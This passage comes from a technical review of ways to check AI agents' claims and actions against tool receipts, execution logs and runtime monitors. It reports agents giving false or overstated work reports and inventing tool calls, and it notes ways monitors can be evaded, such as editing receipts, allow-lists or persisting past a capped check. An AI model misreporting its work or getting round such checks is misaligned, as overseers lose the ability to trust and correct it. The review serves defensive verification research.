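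The strongest labels were quite reliable. A judge model with access to the game's real state found at least 95% of "confirmed" claims true, and at least 91% of "almost certain" ones. But it found 68% of "unknown" claims true early in a game and 54% later. A weak label is therefore a reason to check a claim, but little evidence that the claim is false.

The overall calibration figures are less impressive than the paper suggests. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. Lower is better, so 0.28 is still worse than the 0.25 expected from chance, although Singh and colleagues describe it as well below that level. The score is high partly because "unknown" is counted as a probability of zero, which penalises a model for admitting ignorance.

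### Choosing what to look at next

An agent with a long list of uncertain beliefs can't check them all. In *Align While Search* (2025), Bae, Kim and colleagues had an agent search simulated homes for objects while it kept a probability for each possible location. Before each move, a language model imagined what the agent might find at several locations. The agent then went to the one with the highest expected information gain,

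$$IG(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\right],$$

where $b_t$ is the current set of probabilities and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. Suppose a mug is in the cabinet with probability ½, and in the drawer or on the shelf with probability ¼ each. Looking in the cabinet gains 1 bit of information on average and looking in the drawer gains 0.81, so the agent should try the cabinet.

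With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method succeeded in 76.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 60.5% for the best other training-free method. With GPT-4 it came second, at 90.0% compared with 93.3%. The improvement came from using the beliefs, while maintaining them did little by itself. An agent that updated its probabilities and always tried the most likely place succeeded 82.4% of the time. One that never updated its initial guesses succeeded 82.8% of the time but took more steps. Choosing by information gain raised the success rate to 87.4%.

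Bae and colleagues assume that nothing moves during the search, but the contents of a shared folder or a bank account often change. Information gain also doesn't account for the consequences of being wrong. Before a payment, it is more important to check a small doubt about the supplier's account number than a large doubt about the exact balance.

### Auditing before acting

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, have a model audit its reasoning before it acts or saves anything to memory. The model reasons about the task in four different styles, and software picks two results that differ in structure. The model then checks each for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions and unsupported preconditions. It rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the model had guessed that an arena had 3,700 seats, and the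 audit made it find a source for the number.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, 81.4% of the audited reasoning contained no detected fault, compared with 36.7% for a method in which several agents debate the answer. The share of correct answers was almost the same, at 43.7% with auditing and 43.1% with debate, and it was 43.8% when Yuan and colleagues removed the auditing. They counted faults with the same auditing procedure that the system uses to correct itself, so a large drop in detected faults was to be expected. The audit may still keep unsupported claims out of memory, but these tests involved answering questions and do not show that it prevents harmful actions.

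### When the stated belief does not drive the action

Getting agents to state their beliefs could be wasted effort if they don't act on what they state. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of this in a small grid world, where the model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key and open a door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but tried to go that way anyway.

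The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning to ask which move it preferred and what it believed about its surroundings. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of its six reports changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a related gap in games with hidden information. The beliefs they decoded from the models' internal activity were mostly more accurate than the beliefs the models stated, and acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games.

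In the poker experiments, the models nearly always made the move they had announced, but the announced move did not always follow from their reasoning. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and stated a rule to raise at anything above about 22%, but announced a call. Errors of this kind made up a third of those that could be classified, and an instruction to apply the rule mechanically halved the rate of these errors. Where a decision follows from recorded values by a fixed rule, software can do the calculation instead of the model.

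A mismatch between belief and action isn't always a mistake. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) logs every vote that departs from the player's recorded suspicions. Some are errors, but others are deliberate bluffs or reflect evidence missing from the record. For an agent with real tools, a mismatch is still a good reason to pause.

The best reply to the objection is to check what the action requires as well as what the agent says. A move to the left requires the square on the left to be free. Software that inferred this requirement from the move and checked it against the map would have caught all three collisions with walls, whatever the model believed. Likewise, a payment of 400 requires a balance of at least 400, even if the agent never thought about the balance.

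This still leaves gaps. A developer may not think of every assumption, and a list for a deletion tool could easily omit links that lead out of the folder. An action can also be wrong even when all the assumptions hold, such as paying a real invoice that the user wanted to dispute. Finally, a false belief can cause an agent to do nothing. If it wrongly thinks that someone has paid invoice 117, it makes no payment call, so there are no assumptions to check. Only its statements and notes could reveal the error, so the records are still necessary.

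### Why self-checking is not independent

In all these methods, except for the rewards used in training, a language model makes the comparison using only the observations that the agent collected. The important measure of a check is how often it misses an error when the agent has made one. If the observations are misleading, as a listing that hid the junctions would have been in September, the check will miss the error almost every time.

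Models also overlook errors they can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to mistakes in their own output and to the same mistakes presented as someone else's. Most models corrected their own less often. The measured blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models. Making a model continue with a word such as "But" or "However" recovered some of the missed corrections, which shows that the model had been able to make them.

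It may help to have a fresh copy of the model check the belief records, and to present them as another agent's work. But the copy would still need new readings from a source outside the agent's control.

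## Checking an agent's claims against the record of its tool calls

The execution trace, which the surrounding software writes, is the most convenient source outside an agent's control. If an agent says that a search found five emails and the trace shows three, software can flag the claim before the user reads it. This works only if the agent cannot alter the trace and the checker can find the right entry for each claim.

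### How a receipt works

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues a receipt for every tool call. The model cannot forge these receipts, which are signed entries in the execution trace.

1. The model requests an email search. The runtime, which is the software around the model, runs the search and gets three emails back.
2. The runtime computes a hash of the search terms and another of the output.
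3. It counts the results and copies out key facts, such as the sender and the subject.
4. It signs the receipt with a secret key and stores it.
5. The model receives the output and the receipt's ID, but never the key. It writes its answer and cites an ID for each claim.
6. A checking program looks up each cited receipt, tests the signature and compares the claim with the entry.

If the agent says that Alice sent five emails but the receipt records 3, the checker flags the claim. It would also flag a claim that the search found nothing. If the agent cites a search that never ran, the checker finds no receipt with the cited ID.

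A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, the function NabaOS uses, so a stored hash shows whether a copy of the output is still the original. But anyone can compute a hash, so a forger who changes the output could simply replace the hash too. A keyed signature prevents this by mixing a secret key $k$ into the calculation. NabaOS uses a method called HMAC:

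$$\text{signature}=\text{HMAC}_k(\text{ID},\ \text{tool},\ \text{input hash},\ \text{output hash},\ \text{time}).$$

Without $k$, a forger can't produce the matching signature. The formula leaves out some of the receipt, however.

| Field | Value in the example | Does the printed formula cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt ID | A unique code | Yes |
| Tool | Email search | Yes |
| Hash of the input | A short string | Yes |
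| Hash of the output | A short string | Yes |
| Time of the call | A timestamp | Yes |
| Number of results | 3 | No |
| Extracted facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | No |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |

Under Basu's printed formula, changing the number of results would not invalidate the signature, although Basu writes that it would. Someone with write access to the stored receipts could change the 3 to a 5, and the signature would still pass. The model alone has no such access, but an agent with a general command line on the same machine might. One remedy is to sign every field. Another is to store the full output, confirm that it matches the signed hash, and count the emails again. Storing the output also lets the checker look up details that nobody thought to extract.

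### Protecting and completing the record

HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The printed formula also signs each receipt separately, so deleting one leaves the others valid. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents a tool that solves both problems, from a company Maxwell founded. The tool runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools and signs with a private key. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, which can't create new ones. Each log entry also contains a hash that depends on the earlier entries, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain.

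Maxwell's receipts show whether a call succeeded, returned an error, was rejected by the software before it ran, or crashed partway. An agent that says "I sent the email" may well have tried to, but only a receipt for a successful call supports the claim.

The log covers only the calls that pass through it. Maxwell notes that an agent with direct access to a command line or a built-in web tool can act without leaving a receipt. Even a logged call may differ from what ran if the software records it too early. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 47,828 command-line calls from real sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code's command-line tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. The runtime should therefore record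 the command immediately before it runs. Otherwise, the receipt could match the agent's claim even though a different command ran.

### Labels the agent attaches to its own claims

Many claims are harder to check than a count. Basu therefore asks the model to label each claim with its source, using categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the ways people come to know things. The label determines the check:

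- **Direct tool output**, such as "Alice sent three emails", must match the receipt.
- **Inference**, such as "Alice seems worried about the deadline", needs premises in the record. Here the checker confirms only that Alice's emails exist.
- **Comparison** needs two things that can sensibly be compared.
- **An outside source**, such as a Reuters article, needs a record that the agent fetched the page.
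- **Absence**, such as "no emails matched", needs a search that returned nothing.
- **No evidence** leads to a warning.

A checker that could only pass or fail claims would have to either accept Alice's worry as fact or reject a reasonable inference. Labels that separate inferences from direct output avoid this problem, but the model being checked supplies them. About 92% of responses from Claude, 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open-weight models included the labels, and NabaOS treats the rest as having no evidence. A model can also label a guess as direct output. The checker can then detect when a cited receipt doesn't exist or holds a different number, but it can't reliably tell an inference from an observation.

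If an agent searches for messages from Alice and gets an empty result, that supports "this search found nothing", but not "Alice hasn't written". The same limit applies to the list that showed no payment for invoice 117.

### A test with 1,800 scenarios

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained one of six kinds of planted error, with 200 scenarios per kind.

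| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact, such as another sender's name | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Invented source | 78.4% |

Basu reports that NabaOS caught 91% of the errors overall, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Whether 4% is tolerable depends on how rare real errors are. The best alternative, a small classifier based on features of the response, caught 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the clean scenarios. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences caught 45%, with 12% false alarms.

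These figures don't fit together. Because the six kinds of error are equally common, the overall rate should be their simple average:

$$\frac{94.2+91.3+89.1+87.6+82.3+78.4}{6}\approx 87.2\%.$$

The rates for the four languages average 90.8%, although each language also has the same number of scenarios. Both averages describe the same 1,200 errors, so they should be equal. Every rate in the table should also be a multiple of 0.5%, because there are 200 scenarios of each kind, but none of them is. Averaging over several runs could explain this, but Basu doesn't mention multiple runs. Even at 87%, which is the safer figure to quote, NabaOS would still be well ahead of the alternatives.

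The 12 milliseconds can't include every check either. To catch invented sources, NabaOS fetches the cited pages again, which Basu says takes 200 to 500 milliseconds. Even if it did this only in the 200 scenarios with an invented source, the average over all 1,800 scenarios would be at least 22 milliseconds.

The detection rate for invented tool calls is surprisingly low. Basu planted these errors by inserting an ID that had no receipt, so a simple lookup should catch every one. The misses probably come from an earlier step, such as extracting the claim from the agent's text, in which case better signatures would not help.

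### Errors that agents make on their own

Planted errors tend to be simple, since they are usually made by changing one thing in a correct answer. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied errors that agents made on their own. They sampled 435 work reports from real programming sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%).

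They also classified, by type of error, 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. In one, which closely resembles the email example, an agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory listing showed 10. But wrong quantities made up only 3.2% of the claims, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted to update had not changed. The tests and the push had really happened, so their receipts would have been valid.

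The 69.3% may be too high for reports in general, because users are more likely to notice a repair that doesn't work than a wrong number. Even so, a checker that only matches counts and names would miss many real errors.

Yang and colleagues therefore built a checker around a language model, GPT-6 Astra. It lists the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the record of the work and gives its evidence. On 2,356 claims, it found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of those it flagged were unfaithful. Both methods did much better than Advani's judges, most of which did little better than guessing. The newer model accounts for some of that improvement, but the gap between the two methods suggests that checking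 claim by claim also helps. The human annotators who supplied the right answers worked from the same records, so these figures don't cover errors that the records don't reveal.

Maxwell tested a much smaller checker on 60 live runs, some of which included deliberate tool failures. It caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest responses. Six of these false alarms involved tools whose names the checker didn't recognise. The other seven were sentences of the form "I tried this, but it failed". These seven are more worrying because software that makes an agent rewrite every flagged sentence could teach it to stop admitting failures.

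Failing to find support for a claim is also weaker evidence against it than finding a contradiction. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) applied a strict checker to the numbers in 99 papers written by AI research agents. The checker certified only about a third of the claims that could be traced. Among the 14 uncertified claims that the researchers read from one agent, some values were traceable but appeared in sentences dense with numbers. The agent had computed others while writing and had not saved them to a file. A checker should therefore report "contradicted" and "no support found" as separate results.

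### A valid citation on the wrong claim

Suppose an agent looks up invoice 117 on Monday and correctly reports that the company has paid it. On Tuesday it wrongly reports that invoice 118 is also paid, and the evidence for invoice 117 is attached to that claim. The citation points to a real passage and the trace shows a real lookup, so both pass if the software checks only that they are genuine.

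Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent such mix-ups by tying four things together:

- **The claim**, with its exact position in the agent's answer.
- **The source passage**, with its document, position and exact wording.
- **The execution order**, meaning every recorded event up to and including the answer.
- **The source version** that the agent received, and whether it had permission to read it.

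The software hashes each part and then hashes the results together. In slightly simplified form,

$$D_{\text{joint}}=\text{SHA-256}\left(D_{\text{exec}}\,\|\,h_c\,\|\,\rho_c\,\|\,H_R\,\|\,H_m\right),$$

where $D_{\text{exec}}$ is the hash of the events, $h_c$ the hash of the claim, $\rho_c$ the claim's position, $H_R$ the hash of the source references and $H_m$ a hash that identifies the run and the source version. The symbol $\|$ means that the software joins the pieces end to end. Monday's evidence no longer fits Tuesday's claim, because $h_c$ and therefore $D_{\text{joint}}$ would be different.

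The researchers made 1,280 swaps and alterations to valid receipts, and the method detected 1,275 of them. The joint hash detected 99.2% of the claims the researchers had moved, while a simpler system that stored a citation and a trace under the same run number detected 22.7%. Checking a receipt took about half a millisecond.

These are plain hashes, so someone who can rewrite the whole record can recompute all of them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a trustworthy recorder. Signing $D_{\text{joint}}$ with a key that the agent can't reach, as in NabaOS, would protect the record after the recorder has written it.

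A correctly attached passage may still not support the claim, so the system checks for support separately. Two annotators labelled 384 pairs of claims and passages, and a third settled disagreements. In half of the pairs, the passage supported the claim. The table shows how several checks performed on all 384 pairs. False acceptance is the share of unsupported claims that a check accepted. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of accepted claims that were supported and recall $R$ is the share of supported claims that the check accepted.

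| Check | F1 | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt is valid | 0.676 | 93.75% |
| The passage contains at least half of the claim's words | 0.802 | 32.3% |
| The same, plus rules for numbers, names, dates and opposites | 0.8865 | 7.3% |
| A language model judges the support | 0.883 | 12.0% |

The first row is a good reason never to show users a valid receipt as proof that a claim is right. The result in the third row is impressive for a set of fixed rules that runs in a quarter of a millisecond. The rules require every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage, and they reject a claim that uses the opposite of a word in the passage, such as "opened" for "closed". False acceptance rose only to 9.4% on kinds of wording that the researchers had held back during development.

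The rules are narrower than these results suggest. Of the 23 listed pairs of opposites, 15 are pairs of colours, and none covers the word "not". As listed, the rules would accept the claim "the payment was approved" based on the passage "the payment was not approved", because the passage contains every word of the claim. A company checking payments would need its own list and test.

### Replaying a shopping session

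Some claims depend on a series of events. A shopping assistant that says "your cart is empty" is right only if every item the customer added has since left the cart. In *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce*, Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues (2026) check such claims by replaying the session's log. They all work at Rezolve AI, which sells shopping assistants.

Their software starts with an empty cart and updates its state after each event, so that $x_t=f(x_{t-1},e_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state after event $e_t$. The state consists of the cart's contents, whether checkout has started and whether an order is complete. The assistant states its beliefs in labelled fields, and four rules compare them with the replayed state. Two rules cover the cart (whether it is empty and which items it contains), one covers checkout and one covers order completion.

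On 90 real sessions from two shops, four models answered questions about the cart and checkout correctly 86.2% to 96.6% of the time when they had only a summary of the session, and 99.5% to 100% of the time when they also had the replayed state. The replayed state contained the right answers, so these results don't measure how well the rules catch errors. They do support having software compute whatever facts it can from the log and give them to the model, instead of leaving the model to work them out.

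Replaying a log works only if the log is complete. At one shop, every session reached an order but only 67.6% reached the cart stage, so some events were probably missing. In the company's user study, a customer also received a "verified" answer that they had not started checkout but that their order was complete. A simple rule that an order requires a checkout would have flagged this, whatever the log contained.

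Customers can't be relied on to spot the errors. The study's 42 participants, recruited through the company and personal networks, generally trusted verified answers more. But in one scenario, 71% of those who saw a false statement about checkout judged it correct, while only 29% of those who saw the verified version judged that version correct.

### When the tool itself is wrong

A receipt proves what a tool returned, but not that the output was true. If a banking tool returns an old balance, the receipt is valid and the agent's claim matches it. Maxwell notes that a malicious server can similarly produce a validly signed false receipt. Receipts do expose text that imitates a tool result, because no receipt matches it, but correcting a real tool's error takes another source, such as a direct reading of the environment.

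In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims that NabaOS marked "Fully Verified" were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool's output was wrong. The tools were simulated, so the remaining 1.3% doesn't show how often real tools return false data. Basu warns that the "Fully Verified" label could give users a false sense of security. "Matches the tool's output" would be more accurate.

### Proofs that the model ran correctly

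A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can be used to prove that a particular language model produced a particular output from a particular prompt. A customer can then confirm that a provider has not substituted a cheaper model, while the provider keeps the model's weights secret. But if the model reads that there are three emails and writes "five", the proof is still valid, because the model did compute that answer.

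| What went wrong | Does a receipt expose it? | Does a proof of computation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a tool call | Yes | No |
| The agent reports five emails instead of three | Yes | No |
| The provider runs a cheaper model | No | Yes |
| The tool returns an old balance | No | No |

Basu also objects that such proofs take minutes per query. That was true of zkLLM, an earlier system, which took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Proving has since become faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about six cents. That is still more than 40 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose weights are already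 public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does keep the weights secret. Working in batches, it proves short stretches of text from a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second.

Sable's guarantee applies to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, so a company that wants the guarantee must serve that version to its users. The whole-number version's most likely next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions in a test text.

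Receipts and proofs could be combined. A proof doesn't check the prompt, which includes the results of the agent's earlier tool calls, so someone could insert a false result and then prove that the model processed it correctly. If each tool result also had a receipt, an outside auditor could confirm that a known model wrote a given answer after receiving real tool outputs. This might be worth the extra work if the auditor doesn't trust the company running the agent, but a user who only wants to know how many emails Alice sent needs just the receipt.

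## Checking the environment itself with rules that must hold

A fresh reading of the environment can show that a tool result is outdated, which a receipt can't. But monitoring software that finds 165 in a customer's account also needs a rule to determine whether 165 is the right amount.

Suppose an agent has to refund 45 for a returned kettle. The customer has 120 and the merchant has 5,000. Four kinds of rule apply:

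- A precondition must be true before an action may run. Here, the customer must have paid 45 for the kettle and returned it in time, and nobody may have refunded it already.
- A postcondition must be true once the action has run. The customer should have 165 and the merchant 4,955.
- An invariant must hold at all times, or before and after every action. A refund only moves money, so the total of all the accounts must stay the same.
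- A frame condition requires that nothing else changes. No other customer's balance may move.

In *ToolGate* (2026), each tool $t$ has a contract of the form $\{P_t\}\ t\ \{Q_t\}$. If the precondition $P_t$ holds before the tool runs, the postcondition $Q_t$ must hold afterwards. The notation goes back to Tony Hoare's 1969 work on proving programs correct. ToolGate tests $Q_t$ on the result the tool returned, so a tool that reports a refund it never made could still pass. A monitor that reads the balances again would detect the missing refund.

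### Four faulty refunds

To see which rule catches which error, add a second customer with a balance of 0. The three accounts then hold 5,120 in total.

| What happened | Customer | Second customer | Merchant | Total | Rule that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 165 | 0 | 4,955 | 5,120 | None |
| No refund | 120 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,120 | Postcondition |
| Double refund | 210 | 0 | 4,910 | 5,120 | Postcondition |
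| Refund to the wrong customer | 120 | 45 | 4,955 | 5,120 | Postcondition and frame condition |
| Right refund for a wrong reason | 165 | 0 | 4,955 | 5,120 | Precondition |

A conservation rule, which only requires the total to stay the same, catches none of the four faults. It is still worth having because it catches other errors. For instance, if the software credits the customer without charging the merchant, the total rises to 5,165.

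The postcondition is weaker than the table suggests, because it depends on when the monitor tests it and where its numbers come from. If the agent announces a refund but never calls the payment tool, the monitor never tests a postcondition attached to that tool. The monitor therefore also has to compare the balances with the user's request when the agent says it has finished.

The postcondition can miss a double refund if the agent makes two separate calls. The balance goes from 120 to 165 and then to 210, so each call adds exactly 45, as required. The precondition that nobody has refunded the kettle would stop the second call. An invariant that caps an order's refunds at the price paid would also catch the error, since the refunds now total 90 against a payment of 45.

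A refund to the wrong customer passes every balance rule if the monitor takes the account number from the agent's call. The monitor checks that this customer's balance rises by 45, and it does. The monitor should instead use the order records to find out who paid for the kettle.

A refund that should have been refused, such as one for a kettle returned after the deadline, leaves the same balances as a correct refund. No rule about balances can catch it, so the monitor has to check the order itself.

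### The same rules for files

A single command can change thousands of files. The main precondition is that all of them lie inside the workspace, the folder that the agent may change. A monitor can check this, and the frame condition, in four steps:

1. Ask the operating system for the real location of each file, following every link along the way.
2. Do the same for the workspace, then compare the locations folder by folder. Comparing the text is not enough, because `/work/copy-old` begins with the same characters as `/work/copy` but is a different folder.
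3. Before the action, compute a hash of every file that should stay the same, and store the list where the agent can't write.
4. After the action, compute the hashes again and compare the two lists. A missing or altered file breaks the frame condition.

The path rule in steps 1 and 2 would have stopped the deletion of 48,000 files in September, because the junctions pointed outside the copy. The hashes alone would only have revealed the damage afterwards, so they are most useful with a backup or a trial run on a disposable copy.

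Hashes catch some changes that the path rule misses, such as edits made through a hard link. A hard link gives one file two names, and resolving one name does not reveal the other. If one name is in the workspace and the other is outside it, an edit through the workspace name passes the path rule but also changes the contents found under the outside name.

A monitor can't always determine in advance which files a command will touch, since a script may compute the paths as it runs. In those cases, it is safer to have the operating system make everything outside the workspace read-only for the agent. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints by what can break them. A rule in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it, while a rule in code fails only if the check has a bug. Withholding a capability is the strongest constraint because the model has no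 way to break it.

Simpler assumptions about files are cheap to check. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied 4,398 past runs of a coding agent. In 43.9% of them, the agent made at least one call that assumed something false about its environment, such as a file that did not exist or a missing Python module. Their tool lists the conditions that a proposed call takes for granted and tests them on the live project without changing anything:

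$$H(a,s)=\{p\in\phi(a) : \psi(p,s)=\text{false}\}.$$

Here $\phi(a)$ is the set of conditions that action $a$ assumes, and $\psi$ tests each condition $p$ in the current state $s$. The tool raises an alarm if $H$ is not empty. If it cannot determine a condition or a test is inconclusive, it allows the call.

On 2,508 labelled calls from failed runs, 94.0% of the tool's alarms were correct. The reported F1 of 0.817 implies it found about 72% of the faulty calls. A check typically took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 17.7 seconds for the best language-model judge, which was also less accurate. In live tests on 79 tasks, the warnings cut the agent's running time by 15.8% without reducing the number of tasks it solved.

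The main benefit was saved time, because such calls usually fail with an error message anyway. A call that succeeds on the wrong file is more dangerous. A path that runs through a junction exists, so it passes an existence check, and only the workspace rule can stop it.

### How a monitor works

For over fifty years, engineers have compared the world with a plan during the plan's execution. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes PLANEX, the program that carried out plans for Shakey, a Stanford Research Institute robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Each planned step had preconditions and expected effects. Before every move, PLANEX searched for the latest step from which the rest of the plan could still reach the goal. If a push had failed, the robot tried it again, and if a box was already in the right place, it skipped the push. If no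 step qualified, the robot needed a new plan.

Software engineers developed a similar practice called runtime verification, in which a monitor tests a running program against formally stated rules. It covers only the run in progress, whereas a proof covers every possible run. For an AI agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools:

1. The model proposes a refund, and the monitor holds the call.
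2. The monitor reads the order and the balances through its own read-only connection to the database, without using the agent's tools or context.
3. It tests the preconditions and invariants.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or returns a correction, such as "this order belongs to another customer".
5. If the call runs, the monitor reads the balances again and tests the postconditions, the invariants and the frame condition.

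(Another payment could still change the balances between the check and the refund.)

The separate connection in step 2 matters because the page an agent acts on can be wrong. Veer, a system for web agents described in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), works much like PLANEX. It rereads the page before each step, compares the actual change with the expected one and makes a new plan if they differ. But it reads the same page the agent acts on, and a payments page could show "refunded" when no money has moved. The database is therefore the better source for checking a refund.

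Some rules also depend on other systems. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) therefore separates what the environment must supply from what the agent must do. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service provides a valid refund limit and require the agent to stay within it. If the service fails, the agent has not broken the contract, but there is no evidence that the refund is acceptable, so a cautious monitor would hold the payment.

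### Checking a plan before it runs

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) sorts 38 studies by when the checking happens. Fifteen check a whole plan before it starts, eight check individual actions during the run, and six check the record afterwards. The other nine have no defined time for checking. These proportions are rough, because a repeated search found ten relevant studies that the original search had missed.

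Some mistakes can be found before an agent does anything. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write preconditions and postconditions for each step of an agent's workflow, then used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to confirm that earlier steps supply whatever each step requires. If a refund step needs an order number and no earlier step looks one up, the workflow fails this check. The proof assumes that every step does its job, so it can't show that the order number is right or that the merchant has enough money. A later stage examines the record of a run to find the step that went wrong.

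For each of two benchmarks, the researchers picked three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the models solved 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. This is encouraging, but the passing workflows may also be better written in other ways. A stronger test would be to repair only the faults that Lean found in the failing workflows and run them again.

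### Checking each action during the run

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules that apply while an agent works. Each rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response. For example, the trigger may be a bank transfer, the condition that the recipient is not a family member, and the response to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider. Rules can run before an action, after its result arrives or when the agent finishes, so they could also check for a refund that the agent announced but never made.

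The researchers tested AgentSpec on 750 requests for risky code and report that it caught over 90% of the unsafe cases. According to their published counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories in which the agent had not written the risky code are excluded. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about 83% of the alarms were correct.

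AgentSpec also stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any dangerous task in ten categories. Without it, the robot had completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule, which allows pouring only into objects on an approved list, prevented 96 hazards. Testing the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds. But people wrote these rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the result is little evidence that AgentSpec would prevent hazards that nobody foresaw.

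AgentSpec determines when a rule runs, but whoever writes the rule has to decide what data each condition checks. Some of the code rules only search the text of the proposed program, for example for unapproved web addresses, and don't check the environment. A rule that checks whether a payment goes to a family member needs a list of family members, and an agent that can edit the list can pass the check by adding any payee to it.

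#### JevAct and the limits of a second look

Many company policies depend on both recorded facts and what people said. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), handles these separately. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 turns a written policy into Python functions and yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the functions compute facts such as the hours since a booking. A smaller model, Kev, answers questions such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. A logical rule then combines the answers, because a policy may accept any one of several reasons for a cancellation. If the proposal fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise it.

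On telecom tasks, JevAct also intervenes when the agent tries to give up. It looks for troubleshooting steps that nobody has tried or ruled out, so it can correct an agent that wrongly believes it has tried everything.

The researchers tested eleven models with and without JevAct, though they did not run every model on every benchmark. They used the airline and telecom tasks of tau2-bench and 800 tasks from BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns. Each agent attempted every task three times.

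| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks solved in all three attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 8 | Up for all 8 | Up for all 8 |
| BFCL | 9 | Up for all 9, by 0.1 to 9.6 points | Up for 4, down for 5 |
| Airline | 6 | Up for 4, down for 2 | Up for 4, unchanged for 1, down for 1 |

The share of telecom tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from 39.5% to 80.7%. GPT-4.1 played the customer in these tests. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead, the change was −1.8 points, within the margin of error. A company should therefore test such a system with its own customers before relying on the published gain.

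In a smaller experiment with GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, JevAct's Python functions alone raised the success rate from 50% to 68%, Kev's questions alone raised it to 57%, and the full system raised it to 72%. Sending every change back once without checking it had no effect, so the content of the checks seems to matter for this model. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, though, random objections helped as much as real ones, so some of the benefit of a monitor may come just from making an agent look again.

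JevAct's functions read earlier tool results rather than the database itself, so an outdated result would make their output wrong too. Replacing those results with fresh readings of the database would make JevAct more like the monitor described above.

#### Binding checks

Once the agent has used up its revisions, at most two, JevAct lets the next proposal through without another check. A persistent agent can therefore do exactly what the check objected to. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, set four conditions for verification that rule this out:

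- The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
- The agent can't override the verdict.
- Each check covers one level of the task (the request, the plan or a single step), so a rejection shows where the fault is.
- After a fixed number of rejections, the system stops and names the level that failed.

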